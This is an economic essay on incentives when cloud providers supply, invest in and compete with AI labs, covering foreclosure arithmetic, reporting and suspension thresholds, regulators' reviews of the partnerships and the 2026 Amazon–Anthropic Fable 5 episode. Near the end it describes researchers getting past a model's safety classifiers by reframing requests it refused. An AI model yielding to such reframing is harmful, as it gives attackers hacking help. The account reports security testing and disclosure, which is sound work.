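A company with a financial interest in a rival, but no control over it, has less reason to hurt that rival. When Gemini wins a customer from Claude, Google gives up 13.4% of the profit that Anthropic would have earned from that customer. This weakens competition between the two, which may be bad for customers, but it also means Google would lose more by shutting Anthropic out. Control with only a small financial interest can be worse than a full merger, because the controlling company can make its rival compete less hard while other shareholders bear most of the loss.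 Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they are much closer to having a financial interest without control.

In *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (2018), Nadav Levy, Yossi Spiegel and David Gilo found that when a firm buys part of a supplier or customer, the profit from foreclosure depends heavily on who owned the target before and how well its governance protects the other shareholders. If a lab gained control of a compute provider by buying 40% of it, then had it refuse to serve competing labs, the lab would keep everything it gained from weaker competition but bear only 40% of the provider's lost profit.

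In the AI industry, providers mostly hold minority stakes in labs, rather than labs holding stakes in providers. If Amazon turned away an unrelated lab to help Anthropic, it would lose all of that lab's rent and receive only about 15% of Anthropic's gain. Amazon therefore has a weak motive to do so, though the motive is stronger if it can easily rent the chips to someone else.

### The arithmetic of a cut-off

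An example with invented numbers shows how these forces combine. A provider sells a lab $10 billion of compute a year at a 30% margin, making $3 billion, and also owns 14% of the lab. If the provider cut the lab off, the lab would find some compute elsewhere but would lose $8 billion of sales and $2 billion of profit. The provider's own model earns a 50% margin.

The provider would lose its $3 billion compute margin plus $0.28 billion (14% of the lab's lost profit), for a total of $3.28 billion. If every departing customer chose the provider's model, it would gain $8 billion of sales and $4 billion of profit. To break even, it would need 82% of the lab's lost sales (3.28 divided by 4) to move to its own model. This share is called the diversion ratio. Few companies could expect one that high, because the lab's customers can also go to other labs, use free models or do without.

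If chips are scarce and the provider can recover 90% of the lost compute margin by renting the same capacity to someone else, it loses only $0.3 billion as a supplier and $0.28 billion as a shareholder. The break-even diversion ratio then falls to 14.5%.

More generally, exclusion pays when the diversion ratio exceeds

[(1 − r) × C + s × L] ÷ (m × S)

where C is the provider's yearly profit on the lab's compute, r is the share of it that the provider can recover by renting to others, s is its stake in the lab, L is the lab's lost profit, S is the lab's lost sales and m is the margin on the provider's own model. The table gives the result for different stakes, keeping everything else the same.

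| Provider's stake in the lab | Break-even diversion, capacity stays empty | Break-even diversion, 90% of margin recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 7.5% |
| 14% | 82% | 14.5% |
| 23.6% | 87% | 19% |
| 100% | Never pays | 57.5% |

If the lab's computing capacity would sit unused without it, the rent the provider would lose by shutting out the lab is enough to protect it, and the provider's shareholding hardly matters. In a shortage, the lab has less protection, and the shareholding provides about half of it.

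Economists who lack better data often assume that departing customers switch to the other sellers in proportion to their market shares. If the lab had 40% of the market and the provider's model had 15%, the diversion ratio would be 15 divided by 60, or 25%. The provider would gain $1 billion from those customers. Overall, it would be $2.28 billion worse off with empty data centres and $0.42 billion better off in the shortage. Exclusion would become profitable once the provider could recover 76% of the compute margin.

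A stake in a second lab makes exclusion more attractive. Suppose half of the lost sales went to another lab in which the provider also owned 14%, and which also earned a 50% margin. The provider's share of the extra profit would be $0.28 billion, exactly cancelling its loss on the first lab. In the shortage, the break-even ratio would fall back to 7.5%. Amazon, which has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI, could be in roughly this position.

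### Why shortage matters so much

A cloud provider normally values a big tenant because replacing it takes time and may mean lowering prices. When customers are queuing for chips, the provider can replace the tenant quickly and is nearly indifferent about which customer it serves. A small benefit to another part of its business can then decide who gets the capacity.

There is some direct evidence that providers think about replacement this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, obtained internal documents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), one provider saw little downside in building capacity for its partner lab because it could resell that capacity or use it internally. The provider was considering what would happen if the lab ran out of money,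 not whether to push it out, but the calculation is the same in both cases.

Replacing a lab with other customers might even raise a provider's income. FTC staff found that some partner labs received much larger discounts than some that the providers advertised publicly. One provider complained internally that a few large customers on steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. Another document, from 2023, described startups that couldn't get the short bursts of capacity they wanted. If those startups would have paid closer to full price, renting to them could have earned a provider more than the margin it lost on the lab, at least for a while. But they couldn't commit to long contracts, so the provider would have been replacing a steady customer with a series of temporary ones.

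A shortage also hurts the lab more, because it can't easily find other chips. If the cut-off in the example cost the lab $16 billion of sales and $4 billion of profit, the break-even diversion ratio would be about 45% with empty data centres and 11% in the shortage.

The example leaves out several things that would make a provider hesitate. The provider's own model needs chips to serve the new customers, and the provider can't rent those chips out, so the 50% margin has to be what remains after charging the model team the market price for its compute. A lab would probably sue over a broken contract. Other customers might fear that they would be next, and every $1 billion of yearly profit lost when they leave adds 25 percentage points to the break-even ratio. In a shortage the provider could replace these customers too, but customers may still remember the broken contract after the shortage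 ends.

The example also counts only one year's profit, while shareholders care about all future years. If Anthropic's share price fell 10% from its listing level, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper. That is as much as it would gain over four years in the example, even if every departing customer chose Amazon's model. The risk of such a loss is probably the biggest deterrent to an open, lasting cut-off of Anthropic. It is a much weaker deterrent to small, deniable steps, such as sending the newest chips elsewhere first, which might slow a lab down without alarming its investors.

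A provider can also profit from the possibility of cutting a lab off without ever doing it, in which case outsiders would see no exclusion. If the provider would gain $1 billion a year in model profit if talks with a lab broke down, it has less to lose from a breakdown and can hold out for a better price. Assuming, as is usual, that the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, and ignoring the provider's shareholding, the lab would pay $500 million more each year.

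### What happened in American television

Television offers better data than AI does, because cable companies have long owned channels that their competitors also want to carry. Gregory Crawford, Robin Lee, Michael Whinston and Ali Yurukoglu studied regional sports channels in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (2018). Using American data from 2000 to 2010, they estimated how much viewers valued each channel, how households chose a cable or satellite company, and how those companies set prices and bargained over fees. They then simulated what would happen if the companies bought or sold the channels.

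Ownership had benefits. A distributor that owns a channel no longer pays a mark-up on it, so it can charge subscribers less and is more willing to carry the channel. When rules required owners to offer their channels to competitors, the simulated takeover of a sports channel cut average cable prices by roughly 1% and raised carriage of the channel by roughly 9%. Without effective rules, owners had reason to withhold some channels or charge competitors more for them, and consumers in some markets were worse off. Crawford and colleagues also estimated that, even under full ownership, each division of an integrated company valued a dollar earned by the other at only about 80 cents.

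The rules didn't cover channels delivered over land lines, and Comcast used this gap to keep its Philadelphia sports channel off satellite television. The Federal Communications Commission later estimated that satellite companies' share of Philadelphia households was about 40% lower as a result. Comcast was the main cable company in the area, so a sports fan who gave up satellite had little choice but to join Comcast, and its diversion ratio must have been high. An AI provider faces more rivals, and most customers who left Claude could choose among several good models.

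The US government lost its best-known court test of the theory. AT&T, which owned the satellite company DirecTV, agreed in 2016 to buy Time Warner, whose Turner division owned CNN, TNT and other channels. The Justice Department sued to block the merger. It argued that after the merger, a blackout of Turner's channels on competing services would send some customers to DirecTV, so Turner could bargain harder and charge those services more. The department didn't argue that AT&T would actually black out the channels.

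The government's expert, Carl Shapiro, built a model on the same quantities as the cut-off example: how many subscribers a distributor would lose without Turner, how many of them would move to AT&T, and what AT&T would earn from each. He estimated that consumers would pay a net $286 million more a year, about 27 cents per subscriber per month. Judge Richard Leon rejected the claim in June 2018. He found the evidence for Shapiro's inputs weak and gave weight to a study by AT&T's expert, Carlton, which found that earlier mergers of this kind had no effect on prices. Turner had also promised distributors that, for seven years, they could take disputes to arbitration without a blackout. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019.

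Neither court rejected the bargaining theory in principle, but the case shows how hard it is to prove in advance. Turner's promise didn't cover HBO, which AT&T acquired in the same merger. HBO disappeared from Dish, a competing satellite service, in November 2018 after a fee dispute and stayed off until 2021. Each side blamed the other, and the blackout alone isn't enough to tell whether the merger caused it.

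### What regulators found about the AI partnerships

No regulator has published a comparable estimate for compute. The FTC study covered only three partnerships (Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic) and used information from the companies only up to September 2024. FTC staff suggested that a provider "might consider limiting access to computing resources" for labs other than its partner. They presented this as something to watch and said that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope. They didn't estimate diversion ratios or report that a provider had denied anyone compute to help its partner.

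The documents also suggest that providers had different intentions. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn about frontier models until its own was competitive. Its diversion ratio would rise as its model improved, so it might have more to gain from weakening the lab later than when it signed the contract. Executives at one provider agreed that it made little sense to spend twice by also developing their own models. A provider without a serious model of its own gains little from excluding its partner, though it might still favour that partner over other labs.

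The partnership discounts are similarly ambiguous. They could be savings like those Crawford and colleagues found in television, where an owner passes on cheaper supply. They could also mean that labs without a cloud investor pay more, which would worry Krattenmaker and Salop. FTC staff didn't study the discounts that providers negotiated with other customers, so we can't tell from their report.

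Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, called that section speculation and told readers to skip it or approach it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of five companies couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry.

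Ferguson was right about the limits of the evidence. However, the document about reselling a partner's capacity comes from the factual part of the report, to which he didn't object. He also thought that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and wanted the FTC to make sure that those companies didn't control AI innovators to weaken that challenge. His concern is close to Carlton and Waldman's theory. His dissent was therefore about how much to infer from limited evidence, and didn't conclude that the partnerships were harmless.

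In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships under merger law and, for differing reasons, took none of them to an in-depth investigation. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) closed the case because Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too low. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had "material influence", the weakest form of control that British merger law recognises. Anthropic has since grown so much that its British turnover is almost certainly well above £70 million, but the CMA generally has only four months to act once a completed deal becomes known.

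The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) described Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as two of the leading models. The CMA examined Google's non-voting shares, its right to be consulted and its importance as a supplier, and found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

The evidence on Microsoft was stronger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Part of that influence came from Microsoft's control over compute, which gave it a way to exert "significant pressure". The published decision redacts what Microsoft did with this power but reports that Microsoft had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. In 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a collaboration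 with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. However, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple.

This is the closest thing on record to foreclosure in an AI partnership, although it concerns where OpenAI could sell rather than an attempt to shut it down. It also dates from when OpenAI could buy compute only from Microsoft. The CMA reasoned that OpenAI's new freedom to use other suppliers would weaken the pressure, but said that closing the case did not mean there were no competition concerns.

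The European Commission likewise looked at Microsoft and OpenAI under merger law. Margrethe Vestager, then its competition chief, announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The test in merger law is whether one company has gained enough influence over another, so it is poorly suited to a supplier that can harm a rival without influencing its decisions. SpaceX, for example, has no known stake in Anthropic but could seriously damage it by withdrawing compute.

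Regulators have since turned to the cloud market as a whole. In 2025 a broader CMA investigation found that competition in cloud services was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). In June 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that AWS and Azure were "gatekeepers", large platforms that must follow special rules of conduct under the Digital Markets Act. They fell short of the Act's usual user and revenue thresholds but were the two largest cloud providers in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission planned to make the designation final that month.

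The current American inquiries are about other companies. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes a reported FTC investigation of the chip designer Arm and a Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has described the risk that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI through prices or "preferential access to compute", without accusing a particular company.

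### Have clouds always hosted their rivals?

Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said in April 2026, when discussing Amazon's investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic, that AWS had competed with its partners from the beginning. He argued that technology companies are too closely connected to avoid this, and said AWS has a principle of not giving itself an unfair advantage (as reported by Digital Today).

Amazon's history supports him. Netflix has run on AWS for well over a decade while competing with Amazon's Prime Video. The database company Snowflake sells its product on AWS and competes with Amazon's Redshift. Amazon has behaved similarly in AI so far. CMSWire's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* reports that the company announced its Nova models alongside a huge new computing cluster that Anthropic would use. AWS earns a fee on every model, so it has good reason to offer the popular ones. Later in April 2026,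 it began to offer OpenAI's models next to Claude and Meta's Llama, according to Fortune (2026).

But Netflix is a reassuring precedent mainly because AWS could serve it without turning anyone else away. Amazon could add ordinary servers fairly easily, and if Netflix had left, Amazon would have lost the rent with no other customers waiting to take its place. This matches the case in the cut-off example where exclusion is profitable only if the diversion ratio reaches 82%. Garman's record is much weaker evidence for a time when Anthropic, OpenAI and the Nova team all want the same chips.

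Amazon's record outside the cloud business is more mixed. In 2020 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon had used private data about independent sellers on its marketplace to help its own retail business. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it made binding promises not to use such data, and the Commission closed the case without finding a violation. AWS is a separate business with different customers, but the episode is still a reason not to rely on a principle when only Amazon can check whether it is being followed.

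Garman's defence is probably sound for an outright cut-off by Amazon, because Amazon has an enormous stake in Anthropic and few of Claude's customers seem likely to choose Nova next. It would be less convincing from Google, because Gemini is a much closer substitute for Claude and Google would gain more of the lost sales. Whether AWS treats its rivals fairly in smaller ways depends on who gets new chips first, how long each customer waits and what each pays. AWS could largely show whether it does by letting an independent auditor compare the Nova team's allocations with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and labs that Amazon doesn't own.

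## How revenue, shares and rival products pull on a safety decision

Suppose the provider in the cut-off example also resells the lab's model and finds that the model may help people carry out a serious cyberattack. The provider could say nothing, tell the lab, tell the authorities or suspend the lab's service. The rent, the shares and the rival model that determine whether a cut-off is profitable also affect the provider's choice.

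### The action threshold

Let q be the chance that the problem is serious, and h what the provider would lose if harm followed and people learned that it had known. Silence then costs the provider q × h on average. Acting costs it c, the revenue and share value it gives up, less g, the profit its own model earns from customers who leave the lab. The provider acts when

q × h > c − g

A provider that cares only about money therefore acts on a serious problem only if the problem seems at least (c − g) ÷ h likely, which is the provider's action threshold. The formula assumes that acting prevents the harm. If acting works only half the time, the threshold doubles.

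Society's threshold is C ÷ H, where C is the total cost to society of acting and H is the total harm to society. C consists mainly of what customers lose when a service they rely on stops. C leaves out most of g because the lab loses roughly what the provider gains.

A provider under-reports if its threshold for acting is higher than society's, because it fails to act on some problems that deserve action. It over-reports if its threshold is lower, because it acts on evidence too weak to justify the disruption. Both terms cover suspensions as well as reports.

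### Suspending the lab or reporting it

A one-month suspension would cost the provider $0.25 billion in compute margin, using the cut-off example's figures of $10 billion of compute a year at a 30% margin. If the suspension cost the lab $0.5 billion in lost profit and emergency compute, the provider would lose another $0.07 billion through its 14% stake, bringing its total loss, c, to $0.32 billion. The lab would lose $0.67 billion of sales that month. If 30% of those sales moved to the provider's own model at a 50% margin, the provider's gain, g, would be $0.10 billion.

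With h at $2 billion, the provider acts if it thinks the chance of a serious problem is above 11%. If C is $0.5 billion and H is $20 billion, acting is worthwhile for society above 2.5%. The provider would fail to act on a problem with a 5% or even a 10% chance of doing $20 billion of harm, because its own loss from the harm is a tenth of society's while its net cost of acting is 44% of society's.

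A report to the authorities can cost the provider much less. Suppose the invented lab, like Anthropic, owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the compute, and a report leads the government to restrict its model for a month. The lab again loses $0.5 billion but still pays for its compute, so c is only $0.07 billion, less than the $0.10 billion the provider's own model gains. The provider then profits from reporting even a weak finding, as long as more than 21% of the lab's lost sales move to the provider's model.

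The table shows the thresholds for providers with different roles, keeping the other numbers the same.

| Provider's roles | Suspends for a month if the chance is above | Reports, with the compute bill still due, if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier only | 12.5% | 0% |
| Supplier and shareholder | 16% | 3.5% |
| Supplier and competitor | 7.5% | Always reports |
| All three | 11% | Always reports |
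| Society's threshold | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Even a provider with no shares in the lab and no model of its own, like Oracle with OpenAI, would be too slow to suspend a customer. Shares make it slower and a rival model makes it faster, so the two effects partly cancel in a provider with the triple role. For reports, the rival model matters most. If only 5% of the lost sales moved to the provider's model, which may be closer to Amazon's position with Nova, the provider would report at 2.7%, almost exactly the level society would want.

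The suspension figures depend heavily on what happens to the idle chips. AWS made an operating profit of $17.77 billion on sales of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That 39% margin would raise the 11% threshold to about 15%, though a 30% margin may be more realistic for partner labs, which get discounts. It matters more that the provider must still pay for the data centre during a month's suspension. If the chips stood idle, it would lose nearly the whole month's rent of $0.83 billion, and its threshold would be about 40%. If a chip shortage let it recover 90% of the margin by renting the chips to others, the threshold would fall just below zero and it would suspend the lab on any pretext.

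### What the share price does to the answer

These figures count the provider's loss on its stake as 14% of the lab's lost profit for one month. Investors would also consider what a report implied about the lab's later years, and might lower the value of the lab's shares by much more than a month's lost profit.

In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, a figure Fortune used in reporting Amazon's and Google's gains. A 1% fall in that valuation would have cost a shareholder with a 14% stake about $1.35 billion. If we use that loss instead of the $0.07 billion in the reporting example, the provider no longer always reports, but does so only when the chance of a serious problem is above 63%.

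Anthropic is worth more now. Its shares traded at around $120 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), so Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $232 billion. A 1% fall would cost Amazon $2.3 billion, which is more than h in the example, so a provider with Amazon's stake would stay silent even if it were certain that the problem was serious. The 1% is a guess, but a fall of about 0.04% would cancel the $0.10 billion gain from the rival model.

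Amazon's managers probably can't ignore a large fall in Anthropic's value, even if they expect it to reverse, because changes in that value affect the profits Amazon announces. Amazon's net income fell 2.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and Xinhua reports that the company blamed this mainly on the comparison with a year earlier, when Anthropic had brought it a pretax gain of $9.5 billion.

But shares belong on both sides of the formula. If the provider keeps quiet and a disaster follows, the lab's shares will fall too, whether or not anyone learns that the provider knew. If a disaster took 20% off Anthropic's share price, Amazon would lose $46 billion, which would raise h to about $48 billion and lower the threshold to 4.6%. With a stake this large, the threshold depends mostly on the ratio of the two share-price falls (1% for the report and 20% for the disaster) and hardly at all on the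 size of the stake.

The ratio could be much worse for harm that is hard to trace. If a model made fraud a little more convincing in dozens of countries, investors might never connect the losses with the lab. If the lab's shares fell by only 2%, the threshold would be 33%. A large shareholder therefore has good reason to prevent a disaster that everyone would blame on the lab, but much less reason to report diffuse harm.

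The provider also has a good reason to warn the lab in private. A warning costs almost nothing and doesn't alarm investors, and the lab may fix the problem. If there is a 70% chance that it will, a later report to the authorities matters only in the other 30% of cases, and the provider's threshold for making one rises from 4.6% to about 15%. Society's threshold also rises, from 2.5% to 8.3%, so telling the lab first isn't suspicious. Security researchers usually warn software companies first too. Private warnings become a problem if the lab does too little and the provider, feeling it has done its part, takes no further action.

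So a provider can be biased towards over-reporting or under-reporting. It is most likely to over-report if the lab must keep paying, the provider's own model is a close substitute and it expects a report to have little effect on the lab's share price. It is most likely to under-report if it would lose rent that it couldn't replace, or if a report would hurt the share price nearly as much as the harm itself. Heim and colleagues are concerned with under-reporting when they warn that partners may collude on false reports.

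The same provider can have opposite incentives depending on the action it is considering. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and has no known stake in it, so SpaceX could well benefit from reporting Anthropic if Anthropic's payments continued. But suspending Anthropic would put at risk a contract worth more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and reporting it might too, since Anthropic can end the contract early.

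### What the formula leaves out

A provider that resells the lab's model also loses its fees when sales stop. Anthropic's fees to cloud companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. In the invented example, this effect is small next to the others. If a fifth of the lost sales had gone through the provider's own store at a 20% fee, the provider would lose another $27 million, and its threshold for a suspension would rise from 11% to about 12%.

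A stake in a second lab has a similarly small effect in the other direction. If half of the lost sales went to another lab in which the provider also owned 14%, the threshold would fall from 11% to just under 10%. The second stake could matter far more if both labs had the same flaw. Many ways of getting round a model's safeguards work on several companies' models. If a provider reported one of them, regulators might also ask about its other investment and its own model, and g could turn negative. Such a provider would probably be keenest to report flaws that its own model doesn't share.

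The effect on reputation is harder to estimate because different audiences may react differently. Regulators and the public may trust a provider more if it reports a dangerous model, but other labs may wonder what it would report about them. If customers worth $0.1 billion in profit left after a suspension, the threshold would rise by five percentage points.

A provider's relations with the government could outweigh all of this. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the two clashed over military use of Claude. A provider that sells to the same government might earn some goodwill by reporting a lab that officials already distrusted, and might hesitate to report one they liked. Officials might also respond more harshly than the safety problem deserved, making both c and C larger than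 the provider expected. *Ett telefonsamtal från största investeraren utlöste Anthropics kris* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in the same month Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about a flaw that Amazon's researchers had found in an Anthropic model, although Amazon had put at least $13 billion into the lab. From the share-price calculation alone, we would have expected Amazon to stay silent.

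Companies also don't decide as a single person would. Like the television divisions that Crawford and colleagues studied, a cloud company's teams may undervalue one another's profits. The sales team that looks after the lab would lose the rent and might get no credit for the shares or the rival model. If it decided alone, it would suspend the lab only once the chance reached 12.5%. The model team would gain from a suspension at any probability. The security researchers who found the flaw may not care about any of this money and may simply think someone should fix it. The company's decision could depend on which of these groups hears about the problem first.

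### Making silence more expensive

Accountants, banks and law firms face a version of this problem because they often learn of wrongdoing by clients whose fees they depend on. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for rules that hold such parties responsible if they could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation but didn't. These rules are meant to supplement penalties on the wrongdoer, which may be too weak or come too late.

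Compute providers fit the description fairly well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI through its chips, describes suspension by cloud providers as "highly feasible" and already common. The main limitation of suspension is that customers can move to a provider in a less strict country or use their own machines. They can also move to another provider in the same country. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law article on securities fraud, criticises earlier theory for assuming that each transaction has a single gatekeeper when several usually depend on one another. Amazon might similarly rely on Google or Microsoft to catch a problem at Anthropic, or expect them to take the business if it acted alone.

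In the formula, gatekeeper liability raises h. To lower the provider's threshold for a suspension from 11% to society's 2.5%, h would have to rise from $2 billion to $8.8 billion. That is a huge penalty, but less than half of the $20 billion of harm. Liability would have much more difficulty offsetting the effect of the share price. If a report would take 1% off Amazon's holding, h would have to reach about $89 billion. Amazon's own possible losses would account for $48 billion of this in the disaster example. It's hard to imagine a court adding the remaining $40 billion or so, which is twice the harm.

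Liability also has little effect if nobody finds out what the provider knew. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the $2 billion becomes $0.5 billion on average, and the threshold for a suspension is 44%. A whistleblower scheme like the one Heim and colleagues suggest would raise h by making discovery more likely, without increasing the penalty.

A provider can also protect itself by not testing the lab's model. Suppose it runs a test and finds a problem with a 10% chance of being serious. It won't suspend the lab, because 10% is below its threshold, but it now carries an expected liability of $0.2 billion that it would have avoided by not testing. The law could address this by holding providers responsible for what a reasonable check would have found. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes a related weakness in which gatekeepers may work harder at escaping liability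 than at preventing wrongdoing. It also discusses a different approach, requiring gatekeepers to report their suspicions to regulators and granting them immunity if they do. That penalizes silence without making the provider pay for everything that goes wrong, though a provider could still file a vague report and consider itself safe.

Raising h too far causes another kind of over-reporting. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled banks that must report suspected money laundering or pay fines. In the model, excessive fines lead banks to report weaker and weaker suspicions, until investigators can no longer tell which ones matter. But Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Both findings could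 be right, because comparing banks before and after inspections tests the effect of closer supervision more than that of very large fines.

A flood of reports seems a smaller danger with AI labs, because there are so few of them. A bank that reports out of fear also treats its customers more or less alike, whereas a cloud provider with a rival model has a reason to single out its competitors. Greater liability for failing to report can't correct that, because the provider already reports too readily, but a penalty for unfounded reports could. In the example where reporting is always in the provider's interest, a penalty of about $82 million for a false alarm would raise the threshold for reporting to 2.5%. The law would have to limit the penalty to reckless or dishonest reports to avoid deterring honest ones, but that limit would make it less effective against a rival with a plausible story.

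Gatekeeper liability can also harm bystanders. Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) analysed the trade-off between giving gatekeepers better incentives and damaging the market they serve. A provider facing an $8.8 billion penalty would probably charge labs more, and might refuse a small lab whose rent couldn't justify the risk. Spier and Van Loo (2024) examine a similar trade-off for digital platforms and argue that economics can help hold platforms accountable while preserving their benefits.

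The legal scholar Lawrence Cunningham would rather reward gatekeepers than threaten them with liability, which can make them unwilling to do the job. In the suspension example, paying the provider $0.17 billion for acting would lower the threshold to 2.5%, but the provider would also collect the money for false alarms. If the government paid only when the problem proved serious, the reward would have to be $6.8 billion, and the public might reasonably object to paying Amazon or Google that much to report a lab they partly own.

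## Reporting a partner and rival: Amazon and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon told the US government about a flaw in a model that Anthropic had released two days earlier. No American law required Amazon to do this, and nobody had offered it a reward. The day after Amazon's report, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from all its customers. Amazon supplied, owned a stake in and competed with Anthropic at the time, so the case tests the incentives described above. But most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and people close to the two companies, who disagree about some of the most important facts.

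### Before the release

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown weaknesses in software and combine several into an attack without human help. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave it to 12 American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own software before hackers had similar tools. About 40 more companies soon joined this programme, called Project Glasswing, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account of the episode.

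The Trump administration already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the government told federal agencies to stop using them. Mythos improved relations for a while. Then Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved for access, and officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the June release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

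### From release to recall and back

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

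Amazon's researchers soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Fable refused a direct request to look for security flaws, but did closely related work when the researchers presented the task differently. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the finding with White House officials and then with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other labs' models.

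Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met about it on Friday morning, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Officials then had three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He argued that the bypass was narrow, but they weren't persuaded. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had turned off both models for everyone.

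According to GeekWire, The Information broke the news of Jassy's calls on Saturday, and the Wall Street Journal reported what he had told Bessent. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

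Lutnick said he had withdrawn the controls after officials evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report significant jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) quickly, and to contribute staff and compute to joint research.

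The government later played down Amazon's part. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

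### Did the government ask, and who else complained?

People familiar with Amazon gave two versions of how the subject came up. One told Politico that Jassy was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Two others told Fortune that the call was arranged to discuss something else, that Jassy mentioned the flaw himself, and that officials then encouraged him to tell Bessent.

Amazon said publicly that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps such conversations private. This suggests that officials asked for its advice, but doesn't confirm it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead wrote that a trusted partner "came forward" with the flaw. Both accounts may be true, since Jassy could have mentioned the problem unprompted and then answered officials' questions. But neither explains why Amazon was testing Fable. Nolan (2026), in *How a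 warning from Amazon*, found it unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests.

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it didn't name them or describe what they had found. Amazon's motives would matter much less if each company had discovered a problem independently, because officials would have had at least five other sources. If the companies were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's tests, they added almost no evidence. Some of them may also have competed with Anthropic.

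### How serious was the flaw?

Very few outsiders have read Amazon's report. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for handling reports of software vulnerabilities. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known weaknesses and new code with weaknesses they had planted. They needed several manual steps to turn Fable's answers into scripts for testing the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work that any model good at repairing software must be able to do.

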